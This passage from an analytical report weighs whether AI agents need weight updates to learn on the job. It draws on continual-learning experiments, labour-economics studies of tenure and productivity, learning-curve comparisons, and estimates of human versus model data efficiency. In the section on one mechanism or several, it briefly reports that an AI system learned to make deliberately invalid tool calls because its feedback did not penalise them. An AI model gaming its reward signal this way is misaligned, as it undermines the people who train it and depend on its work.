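| Retrieving at the right moment | Less reliable as the window fills | Often loaded whether relevant or not | Depends on the search | Needs no search, but recall can fail |
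| Revising | A correction can override an earlier one | Easy to edit, though old rules may remain | Easy to replace, though old copies may surface | Hard to change one fact in isolation |
| Keeping old skills | Weights stay intact | Weights stay intact, but edits can drop old rules | Weights stay intact | At risk |
| Becoming fluent | Only within the session | Model must reread the rule | Model must find and reread the case | Strong |
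| Exploring without feedback | Can plan a trial | Can record what the agent tried | Can find earlier trials | Can train a tendency to explore |

Storage is the easiest ability to supply, since three of the four mechanisms provide it. Noticing errors, finding causes and exploring depend mainly on how well the model reasons and judges, so better memory would help with them only indirectly. Weight updates have their clearest advantage in fluency. That advantage may not matter much for purchase order numbers, because a model can quickly reread a page of rules, but it matters more for the clerk's sense that an invoice looks wrong.

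### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) is the most direct attempt to find when outside notes are enough. Its researchers, mostly at UC Berkeley, tested eight methods of updating a system on the same sequences of tasks. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a playbook of advice, others changed the weights, and two compressed information into small additions or temporary adjustments. Most tests used the small model Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

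In one test the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions by trial and error, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. So a system can forget even when its weights don't change. The best method for accumulating skills was a form of self-distillation, in which training pulls the model towards its previous version. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. But GEPA had to carry a single set of instructions from stage to stage, whereas an office would keep its finance and biology notes in separate files.

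Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that had stayed the same. This time, self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect, a failure the paper called "catastrophic memorizing". Much of the effect came from the test itself, because many of the Wikipedia changes only affected formatting. When the researchers removed those changes and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation neither learned the new facts nor damaged the old ones. Two other methods that change the weights, including an ordinary form of RL, reached about 0.22 on the newest facts, against 0.17 for the untrained model. None of the eight methods kept the facts in a searchable file, which is how most firms would handle facts that change every month.

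The researchers also asked the model to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains little useful evidence, so the model had to learn a weak pattern from thousands of pages. Storing what it learned in weights should work better here than storing it in notes, and rewriting the instructions did fail. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years. That result could easily be luck, because each year had only 50 test reports and accuracy stayed at about 50% on the years the model had already trained on, which would be odd if it had found a real pattern.

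The test closest to office work involved chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40%. The figures don't show which method works better, because the models were different.

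The paper concludes that changing instructions alone is not enough in most of these settings, and that continual learning "is not a single capability". The second conclusion has better support, since methods that did well on one kind of change often did poorly on another. The first may be due as much to the use of small models, which are less able to follow long instructions, as to the limits of notes. The results suggest that weight updates help most when a lesson is spread thinly over many cases or is hard to put into words, and that a changed fact or a new office procedure can usually go in a file.

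### One mechanism or several

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* attributes the problem to one missing connection, rather than several separate abilities, because nothing transfers what a model learns in context into its weights. If researchers built that connection, a model could learn something in context and know it from then on.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap is more fundamental. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a system that learns by changing its weights over millions of steps, and a frozen model trained to imitate it. The frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only temporary activity inside its network, which he considers impossible. On this view, notes can't replace a proper learning algorithm, however well the model writes them. Someone in the discussion suggests letting a model learn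 in context and then training on the results, so that the next version starts with that knowledge. That might work, but it partly supports Byrnes's argument because it still changes the weights.

Brains use several systems, so the fact that one brain does everything the clerk does doesn't show that a single mechanism is enough. Transformer describes the hippocampus as storing new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Nested Learning imitates this kind of division within one design, using layers that update at different speeds. Its lead author doubted that this would be enough for continual learning, and Liu thought it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Google didn't test whether the system could pick up new skills in real settings.

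A model that updates its weights from experience would also learn bad lessons as readily as good ones. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls this way, because its feedback failed to penalise them. Someone who believes in a single mechanism could answer that a good enough learner would learn to check its feedback, because checking improves its results, much as children gradually get better at studying. This seems possible, but the learner would need plenty of experience in which checking helped, and that experience is scarce in jobs where nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right.

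The abilities affect one another, so improving one may improve others. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that a model which can tell from context what task it is doing can make more targeted changes to its weights, and so forget less. Dorovatas and colleagues also want to combine in-context learning with learning in the weights, using context to generalise quickly from a few examples. Infinite Faculty leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and training would be enough, or whether developers will have to remove the boundary between context and weights.

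The bundle view fits the evidence better for current systems. Their ability to store information has improved far more than their ability to use it, and no method in the July tests did well at everything. If that continues, AI will first learn the parts of a job where mistakes show up quickly and someone can write down how to fix them. An agent would learn the hospital's invoice rules well before it learned which late payers respond to a phone call.

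## How much human work depends on learning on the job

If the accounts clerk moves to another firm, she can still use her knowledge of sales tax, but her knowledge of the hospital's purchase orders will be useless unless the new firm sells to the same hospital. In 1964, the economist Gary Becker built a theory of training on this distinction between general skill, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, and firm-specific skill, which makes a worker more productive at only one.

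Patel's premise that workers are valuable mainly for what they build up on the job covers both general and firm-specific skills. A developer can train general skills into a model once and sell it to every customer, so broader training might give a model what it needs if those are most of what people learn at work. But if people mostly learn how one employer does things, the model would have to get that knowledge from each firm, either by learning it in the workplace or by reading it somewhere.

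Becker's theory offers a way to find out which. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) summarises his argument that employers in a competitive labour market won't pay for general training but will pay for specific training, because workers can't take it to another firm. A worker with specific skills is worth more to her current employer than to any other, so the employer has a reason to share some of that extra value with her to keep her. Time spent with one employer, or tenure, should then raise pay by more than the same number of years working elsewhere. Mincer and Jovanovic (1979), in *Labor Mobility and Wages*, attributed roughly a quarter of lifetime wage growth to firm-specific experience, half to general experience and the rest to moves between employers. Economists have argued ever since about whether the firm-specific part is large or close to zero.

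### Why pay is a poor guide

Workers who have been with an employer longer usually earn more, but this could happen without any learning. Suppose half of all new hires get jobs that suit them and pay $20 an hour, and the other half get jobs that don't and pay $16. Nobody ever gets a raise. The badly matched leave after two years and the well matched stay for ten. New hires then earn $18 on average, while everyone with more than two years' tenure earns $20. In a survey, pay would appear to rise by 11% with tenure, although no worker's pay had changed. The same pattern would appear if more able workers earned more and stayed longer.

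Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, separated the effect of tenure from the quality of the job match by using only the variation in tenure within each job. For someone observed in each of the first nine years of a job, they replaced tenure with its distance from that person's average, which runs from minus four to plus four. These distances average zero whether the match is good or bad, so they can't reflect its quality. They estimated that ten years of tenure raised pay by only about 7%, and attributed most wage growth to general experience and to people changing jobs until they found one that suited them.

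Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, used a different calculation and got a much larger figure. He concluded that ten years of seniority raised the typical American man's pay by over 25%. Pay growth within a job reflects both another year with the employer and another year of general experience. Topel estimated the value of experience by comparing the starting pay of new hires with different amounts of it, then subtracted that from pay growth within jobs. He considered the result a lower bound because experienced new hires have had longer to find a good match. Their starting pay therefore overstates the value of experience, so subtracting it understates the value of tenure.

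Altonji and Williams (2005) reanalyzed the data behind both studies in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?* and estimated that ten years of tenure raises wages by about 12%. They thought this was probably too high because of how all three studies measured wages. They also found signs that the return to tenure had increased over time.

The range has not narrowed since. *Returns to Tenure* (Theodoropoulos and Singleton, 2026) reviewed 47 studies, whose estimates of the return to ten years of tenure run from near zero to almost 30%, with many between zero and 5%. It then applied the competing methods to the same British payroll records, covering about 154,000 spells of employment. Altonji and Shakotko's approach gave just under 7% after ten years. A method that accounted separately for the quality of each match, then borrowed steps from Topel, gave a return that couldn't be distinguished from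 zero. So at least some of the disagreement comes from the methods, not from differences between countries or decades.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. A firm that has a good year tends to both raise pay and hire many people, so its wages are high when its average tenure is low, which makes the estimated return to tenure too low. Correcting for this raised estimates by 20–40% in German and Portuguese data. If the original estimate is 5%, the corrected one is still only 6 or 7%.

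Even a large return to tenure wouldn't show that the skill was specific to the firm. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* reports that Topel's 25% return almost vanishes once the calculation includes total years in the industry. Theodoropoulos and Singleton describe a related finding that workers who lost their jobs kept much of the pay their old tenure had earned them if they found work in the same industry, but lost much more if they changed industry. A developer could teach a model once how an industry works, so these results support the view that broad training will be enough.

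Wages don't help much, however, because low returns to tenure are compatible with a lot of firm-specific learning. If no other firm would pay for a hospital clerk's knowledge of her hospital, her employer can keep most of its value. Pay can also rise with tenure without any learning, for example where a company underpays new staff and overpays long-serving ones to discourage people from leaving. Wages are evidence of how workers and employers divide the value of what workers know, so to find out how much workers have learned, we need to look at what they produce.

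### What people produce as they gain experience

Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear, in *Tenure and Output* (2008), had unusually good data from a company that fits car windshields. Most installers work alone, so the company's records show how much each one produces. Output was 53% higher after a year than at hiring, and most of the improvement came in the first eight months. Pay rose much less over the same period, so an estimate of learning based on these workers' wages would have missed much of it.

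Managers report something similar. Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, surveyed Danish firms and found that workers' productivity grew faster than their wages early in a job. According to Theodoropoulos and Singleton, the managers also regarded earlier relevant experience as only a partial substitute for time in the job. These are managers' opinions rather than measurements of output, but they cover jobs whose output can't be counted.

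The gains seem to come early. Andrew Weiss studied newly hired production workers and found that they improved a lot in the first few months, but not noticeably after six. Patel says his video editors need about that long, though factory work may not be a good guide to editing. Theodoropoulos and Singleton cite a study of Belgian firms in which a longer-serving workforce raised productivity more in routine, less complex work than in other work. Patel's examples, which are mostly about taste and judgement, suggest that experience would matter more in complex work.

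None of these studies shows how much of the improvement workers would keep if they changed employers. An installer who joined a rival company would presumably still know how to fit a windshield. The best evidence on this comes from heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used records of more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Talent and career experience can't explain any difference between the same surgeon's results at different hospitals in the same quarter.

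Surgical skill seems to be partly specific to the hospital where the surgeon practises it. Huckman and Pisano compared each patient's chance of dying with the number of bypasses the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter, at that hospital and elsewhere. They adjusted for how ill the patient was and for the past results of both the surgeon and the hospital. A large increase in a surgeon's volume at the same hospital (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in mortality, from a typical predicted risk of 1.8%. An equivalent increase at other hospitals went with a fall of 0.01 points, which could easily be chance.

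This result is striking for people with up to seven years of training after medical school, but it could have more than one cause. A surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may get the best nurses and anaesthetists. When Huckman and Pisano adjusted for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses, volume at that hospital still mattered, but its effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of volume elsewhere. They also couldn't tell whether surgeons had learned to work with a particular team or had suited it from the start. If the surgeons had learned, the team probably had too. Experienced surgical teams often operate with very little talking, partly because of what the nurses know.

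### When the organisation does the learning

Learning on the job greatly reduced defects at one car plant. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed about 190,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just redesigned its product and reorganised its production line. Sensors and workers recorded problems at hundreds of points along the line. Average defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10 by the end of the production year.

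Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers. They had only watched the first shift for a week, but had slightly fewer defects than it did from the beginning. If the learning had been in the workers' heads, the newcomers should have had many more. Absences also had little effect on quality, and the stations on the line that caused the most trouble by day usually did so at night too, although different people worked at them. The first shift may have passed on everything it knew in that week, but this wouldn't explain why the second shift did better.

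Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the learning had gone into the plant's equipment and procedures. Each team had a whiteboard where workers wrote down problems, and managers came by about every two weeks to fix those they could at reasonable cost. Once someone had adjusted a badly placed tool, nobody on either shift had to learn to work around it.

A plant can get much better at making cars even if each worker starts with only what a week of watching can teach. This resembles an AI system whose weights stay frozen while its notes, tools and instructions improve, and it supports the view that agents with good notes could do without changes to their weights. But workers had to notice the problems before they could write them on the whiteboard, and managers had to decide which ones were worth fixing.

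The lessons didn't transfer well to new products. When the plant introduced a second version of the car, its defects started well above the first version's current level and took about four weeks to fall to it. Defects on a third version did not fall to that level within the year, and while the plant was starting production of it, defects on the first version rose by almost 30%. The second shift had needed no such relearning, so changing the task disrupted this plant more than bringing in different workers did.

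Aircraft manufacturing depends more on what the workers know. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) examined the 250 Lockheed L-1011 airliners built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth of the labour the first had, but the hours then rose again. Demand was erratic, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Layoffs dispersed experienced workers, and when production recovered the company often couldn't get them back. Its union contract added to the problem, because one vacancy could set off a chain of up to ten moves, with people retraining at each step. Benkard found that the company's experience lost value over time, and that only part of it carried over to a new model with a shorter fuselage.

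*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany to test how easily firms can replace people. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average and they became more likely to stay, with the raises concentrated among people in the same occupation. Pay should not have changed if the firm could immediately replace the dead worker with someone just as good. These colleagues probably became more valuable to the firm because they could fill in better than anyone from outside. An earlier version by Jäger and Heining reported that people in other occupations lost pay when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, presumably because they had depended on that person's work.

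The implied cost of replacing a worker is large, but it includes finding and recruiting someone as well as the time the newcomer takes to learn. An AI system would avoid much of this cost regardless of what it knew, since a firm can start another copy of the same agent in minutes. A firm using AI agents would also have an advantage over Lockheed, because if an agent learned a job and the firm saved the result, the firm would not lose the knowledge through layoffs or resignations. On-the-job learning is therefore worth more in an AI than in a person, even if it turns out to be less necessary.

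### When a learner overtakes a better starter

Studies of learning in factories usually use a learning curve, in which the time or cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units a person or plant has completed doubles. On an 80% curve, each doubling cuts the time by 20%. The aircraft industry adopted the 80% curve in the 1930s, and the car plant's defects fell at nearly the same rate, 18.8% per doubling.

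The curve makes it possible to compare someone who learns with a worker who starts out faster and never improves. Say a person needs 100 minutes for the first unit of some task and follows an 80% curve. The time for unit *n* is then

$$T_n = 100 \times n^{\log_2 0.8} \approx 100 \times n^{-0.322}$$

The second unit takes the person 80 minutes, the fourth 64 and the fifth 59.6. If an AI agent takes 60 minutes every time, the person is faster from the fifth unit onwards. But because of the slow start, the person's total time doesn't fall below the agent's until the thirteenth unit. If people typically leave before then, the agent is the better choice even though it never learns.

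The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table shows the first unit on which the person is faster than the agent, for three learning curves and three levels of agent performance.

| Person's learning curve | Agent needs 60 minutes | Agent needs 40 minutes | Agent needs 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (fast learner) | 3rd | 6th | 23rd |
| 80% | 5th | 18th | 149th |
| 90% (slow learner) | 29th | 415th | about 39,700th |

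On the 80% curve, cutting the agent's time from 60 minutes to 20 moves the crossing point from the first week of many jobs to around the first year. On the 90% curve, the same cut moves it beyond the end of most careers. How good models are before they start a job therefore matters a lot, because a large enough head start can make learning irrelevant in practice, even though the learner always overtakes the agent eventually.

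Agents also get faster when their developers release new models. By the twentieth unit, the person on the 80% curve needs about 38 minutes. If a new release then cuts the agent's time from 60 minutes to 30, the agent is faster again until the 43rd unit. A person who does the task ten times a day will regain the lead within the week, but one who does it once a month will need almost two years, and several more releases will have come out by then.

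For the same reason, the variety of a job matters as much as its length. A clerk might deal with thirty kinds of problem, each four times a year. If practice on one kind doesn't help with the others, she won't overtake the 60-minute agent on any of them until her second year. Real tasks overlap, so she would probably overtake it sooner, but the car plant's trouble with new versions suggests that experience can carry over less than one would hope. People therefore have the greatest advantage over a frozen model in jobs where they do similar things very often, but those jobs also leave the most records for a developer to train on.

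### What customer-support transcripts already contained

Customer support depends on learning on the job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 human support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, which made it possible to compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

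The assistant had learned from millions of transcripts what the most successful agents did differently. Many of these lessons were tacit knowledge that is hard to put into a training course, according to *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR. Agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after six.

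So the software gave new staff part of what they would otherwise have gained from time on the job. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that a model can take from records what a new employee needs months to learn. It goes further than his example of a codebase, because nobody had written the transcripts to teach the job. It also weakens the idea that a system has to practise to acquire tacit knowledge, because the transcripts contained thousands of examples of the best agents calming angry customers, even if those agents could not have explained how they did it.

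Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gains were largest on relatively rare problems. That fits the learning-curve arithmetic, because an individual agent might see a particular fault twice a year and never get much better at handling it, while the company as a whole has seen it hundreds of times. Software that draws on everyone's calls can start with all of that experience.

This has limited implications for Patel's premise. Human agents still handled the conversations, so the study doesn't show that the software could have done the job alone. The software did little for the best agents, as one would expect of a tool that passes on their own methods. Somebody had to discover those methods first, and will have to discover new ones when the product changes. A company with thousands of people doing the same work can also justify building such a tool, unlike Patel's biologist with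 her macrophage slides.

The study also reveals a problem with using human learning curves to predict what an AI will need. Much of what agents learned in their first months on the job was already in the company's files. They learned it slowly because no one can read a million transcripts, so the rise in their performance with tenure before the assistant was introduced suggested that the job took at least six months of practice. That curve measured how quickly people improve with the information and time they have. It didn't show how much of the improvement required practice and how much a faster reader could have achieved on the first day. The 53% gain among windshield installers is ambiguous in the same way. Some of it may come from manual skill, and some may come from knowing facts about particular cars that a model could look up.

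An AI may also have to learn things that these studies don't measure. Because wages depend on scarcity, employers pay nothing extra for an ability that every applicant has. A new clerk can already tell whether a customer is angry or just confused, and knows without a written rule that she shouldn't delete her manager's emails. Studies of tenure leave out what she learned in the twenty years before she was hired. If a model lacks some of that knowledge, it could need to learn more than any wage or output curve suggests, even for a job that people pick up in a week.

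## Whether people need less data than neural networks

The accounts clerk has been learning for about twenty years when she starts her first job, but she has heard and read only a tiny fraction of the number of words in a language model's training data. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel put the difference at close to a million-fold and concluded that scaling up current models can't make up for it. If he is right, models would have trouble learning on the job even if their weights kept updating, because few workplaces produce enough experience for such inefficient learners.

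### Counting words

Patel assumes a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. His figure of a million-fold difference would require 200 trillion training tokens, so it fits only the upper part of that range.

Open models, whose developers publish their training token counts, use less data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that disputes most of the gap, lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. The essay puts a 12-year-old's exposure at 100 million words, which may be too high, since studies of young children suggest tens of millions. With 40 million words,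 or about 53 million tokens, the gap to Llama 4 Scout would be 750,000-fold. A ratio of a few hundred thousand therefore seems safer than a million, though the largest unpublished datasets could justify the higher figure.

Sample efficiency refers to how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so these ratios don't measure it. A frontier model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming from its trillions of tokens. An 18-year-old has learned much less of this but can do things the model can't. A proper comparison would measure how much text a model needs to match the teenager on the same tasks.

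### Counting the other senses

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received over fifty times as much visual data as a language model has text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects his figures. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries ten bytes a second, but measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest about ten bits. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20%. A million fibres at ten bits a second, plus 20%, gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by age twelve. If each token of text carries four bits of information, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has received 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

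*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls raw sensory bitrates meaningless because most of that input is predictable. Someone staring at a screen receives millions of bits a second but learns very little from them. Patel accounts for the senses by raising a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which is still far less than the model's total.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Who gets more |
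|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 200 million tokens | 15–40 trillion tokens | Model, by 75,000–200,000 times |
| All senses, in Patel's token estimate | Tens to hundreds of billions | 40 trillion tokens | Model, by roughly 100–4,000 times |
| Output of the retinas by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, by 15 times |

Patel also points out that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, so visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. Byrnes makes the same objection and thinks that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data. Even if it does, a blind child would receive about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age twelve, a seventh of what the text corpus contains. The objection refutes the claim that children get more data than models, but it doesn't restore a gap of hundreds of thousands of times unless one also treats nearly everything a blind child hears and touches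 as redundant. Patel's other example, deaf people who sign and read, is weaker, because a child whose parents sign may see about as much language as other children hear.

### What the genome can store

People may also need less data because evolution has done some of the learning for them. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a pretrained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it can hold at most about 775 megabytes, because it has about 3.1 billion base pairs and each is one of four possibilities, or two bits. Frontier models take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, so the genome has only one bit for every 24,000 of them, which is too few to specify the strength of each connection.

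The genome could still hold rules that make learning much faster. Programmers can design an image network to look for the same shapes everywhere in a picture, which takes very little code and means the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately at every position. The genome's 775 megabytes is also large compared with the language a person hears in childhood. At four bits a token, Patel's 200 million tokens amount to 100 megabytes. Only part of the genome is involved in the brain, but an eighth of the genome could hold about as much information as all that language.

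The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their behaviour to inherited rules. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. The genome can't list every connection in the brain, so Zador reasoned that it encodes compact rules for wiring it. He credited those rules to a long evolutionary search rather than to the individual animal's learning. His case is strongest for abilities that helped our ancestors survive. People don't inherit specific office skills such as processing purchase orders, so whatever evolution contributes to office work has to be more general, such as an interest in other people's intentions or a tendency to look for causes.

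Rewards are also compact enough for genes to supply. Patel thinks evolution may have found good settings for how the brain learns and good definitions of what it should try to achieve. Results on Atari games give some support for this. Agent57, an RL agent that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common test set, including some where earlier agents had rarely found a reward to learn from.

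In his February interview with Patel, Amodei said that language models start from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. He agreed that the difference in sample efficiency is real and puzzling, but guessed that it doesn't matter.

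The analogy explains why the first few trillion tokens might be a poor comparison with childhood, but it is less helpful in explaining later training. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, yet developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, even when the model has finished pretraining.

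### Taking away what people already know

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that tested how much people's quick learning depends on earlier knowledge. The researchers altered a simple platform game so that players couldn't rely on their usual assumptions. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces could bear weight, made similar things look different and turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. Each change slowed people down. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects together, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

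An RL agent playing a smaller version of the game started without knowledge such as that ladders are for climbing, so the changes had little effect on it, except for the change to visual similarity. A large part of the human advantage in such games therefore comes from players' prior knowledge. The experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain without any prior knowledge, because the players still understood that objects persist and that actions have effects.

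Patel's example of driving has the same difficulty. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent 16 years watching things move. Patel says that even counting those years, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which would take 400 million hours at 25 miles an hour, over 4,000 times the teenager's waking hours. Waymo's 200 million miles would take 8 million hours at that speed, less than 100 times the teenager's, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

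Byrnes, replying to the *Dissolving* essay, proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a car. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one existed, companies would have used it instead of collecting so many miles of driving data. *Dissolving* gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive at human level from about two years of varied driving. That is a narrower gap than Patel's, but two years is still hundreds of times longer than 30 hours. The essay's other explanation is that the network has to fit in the car, and a small network needs more data to reach the same standard. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights.

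### Training on a child's share of data

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits language models to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. In the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding, the best first-round entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to arrange the training text from easy to hard made little difference. In 2024 the organisers found that entries which used more computation tended to score higher, and that no entry in the text-and-image section beat the organisers' baseline.

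A neural network can learn English grammar from about as many words as a child does. But a teenager can also plan a trip, follow an argument and tell when a friend is lying, and no BabyLM model comes close to doing these things.

In a 2024 paper, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used data closer to a child's actual experience. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two, paired with transcripts of what people said. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in grammar or concept of an object. Two-year-olds do far more with words than match them to pictures, but the result makes it harder to argue that this first step requires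 special innate mechanisms.

Networks can also learn some games in about the time a person would. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. It did badly where rewards were rare, scoring 100 on *Private Eye* compared with about 70,000 for a person. Byrnes objects that practice inside a model's own predictions is still practice, and that a person replaying a game in his head can't pay attention to anything else. This objection matters for explaining the brain, but an employer who can get only two hours of real experience has no reason to mind if the system spends a week rehearsing it.

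### Buying data efficiency with size and computation

Larger networks learn more from the same data, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel answers with the formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which predicts a language model's error *L* from its number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

*E* is error that no model could remove, and *A* and *B* are constants. For a model that splits its computing budget optimally between size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last term. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so its last term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It could then train on about 8.5 times less data, which is close to the factor of ten that Patel gives.

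Developers often train models smaller than this ideal on extra data, because small models are cheaper to run. Such models would gain more from added size. If the middle term were three times the last, infinite size would cut the data needed about 140-fold, which is still far short of several hundred thousand. However, the researchers fitted the formula to models with no more than about 16 billion weights, and lower error in predicting text is only a rough guide to skill at a job.

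Developers have also had little reason to use less data while the internet supplied it cheaply. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. Another method, in which a model learns how related documents differ and then writes new ones, achieved up to about 60% of the improvement from 20 times more unique data. Both methods use more computation for each real document, and the author expects most further gains to require this too.

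People may also make up for scarce data by processing it more thoroughly. Greenblatt's figure of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime assumes about 10¹⁴ operations a second over 3 billion seconds. An *Appendix* on AI progress uses the same rate. At that rate, a brain performs about 280 trillion operations by age 18 for each of the 200 million words that Patel counts by then. A training run of 10²⁷ operations on 40 trillion tokens uses 25 trillion per token, about an eleventh as many. The comparison is only suggestive, because much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with words.

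Greenblatt's ratio of over 3,000 between such a run and a lifetime depends heavily on the brain's speed, which nobody knows. Open Philanthropy judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match a brain, which would reduce the ratio to about 330. It gave a chance of less than 10% that matching a brain would take more than 10²¹, and at that rate the run would cover less than a month of one life.

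Greenblatt's expectation that human-like efficiency would quickly make models superhuman depends on the lower figures. The *Appendix* estimates that one H100, a chip that rents for about $2 an hour, could run ten human-level minds at 20 cents an hour each. These minds could all learn different jobs and pool the results. The size of the gap matters to people on both sides because it measures how inefficient current models are and how much they might improve if a better algorithm exists.

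### An adult learning something new

Perhaps we should compare what a trained model learns from its context with what an educated adult learns in an afternoon, rather than making the comparison with childhood. Models do well by this measure. The *Dissolving* essay points out that they often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use unfamiliar programming tools after reading the documentation once. Amodei recalled an early case in which a model was given the sizes and prices of some houses and continued the pattern. It had in effect fitted a line to them, although it had never seen that exact list.

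Patel asked Amodei why, if models learn so well in context, companies build RL environments to teach them to use Slack. Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth of training. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a wide range and began to generalise. He expects RL to generalise in the same way as it covers more kinds of task. His hope is reasonable, but his answer implies that in-context learning isn't yet enough for the skills those companies sell.

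Models learn much less efficiently when they have to be trained. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while RL may have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates how little information each attempt provides. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and an attempt at a hard reasoning problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens, so the model can gain less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

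Examples like house prices are less useful for judging how well models learn in context when something is new to them and isn't written down anywhere. The games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are designed to measure this by counting actions.

### Which comparison matters for replacing workers

Models train on a few hundred thousand times as many words as a person encounters, but this matters little to an employer choosing between a model and a clerk, because the developer pays for pretraining only once. Patel accepts this, writing that a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model that does so can then work in billions of sessions. The *Dissolving* essay adds that models could stay 100 times less efficient than people indefinitely and still automate many jobs quickly.

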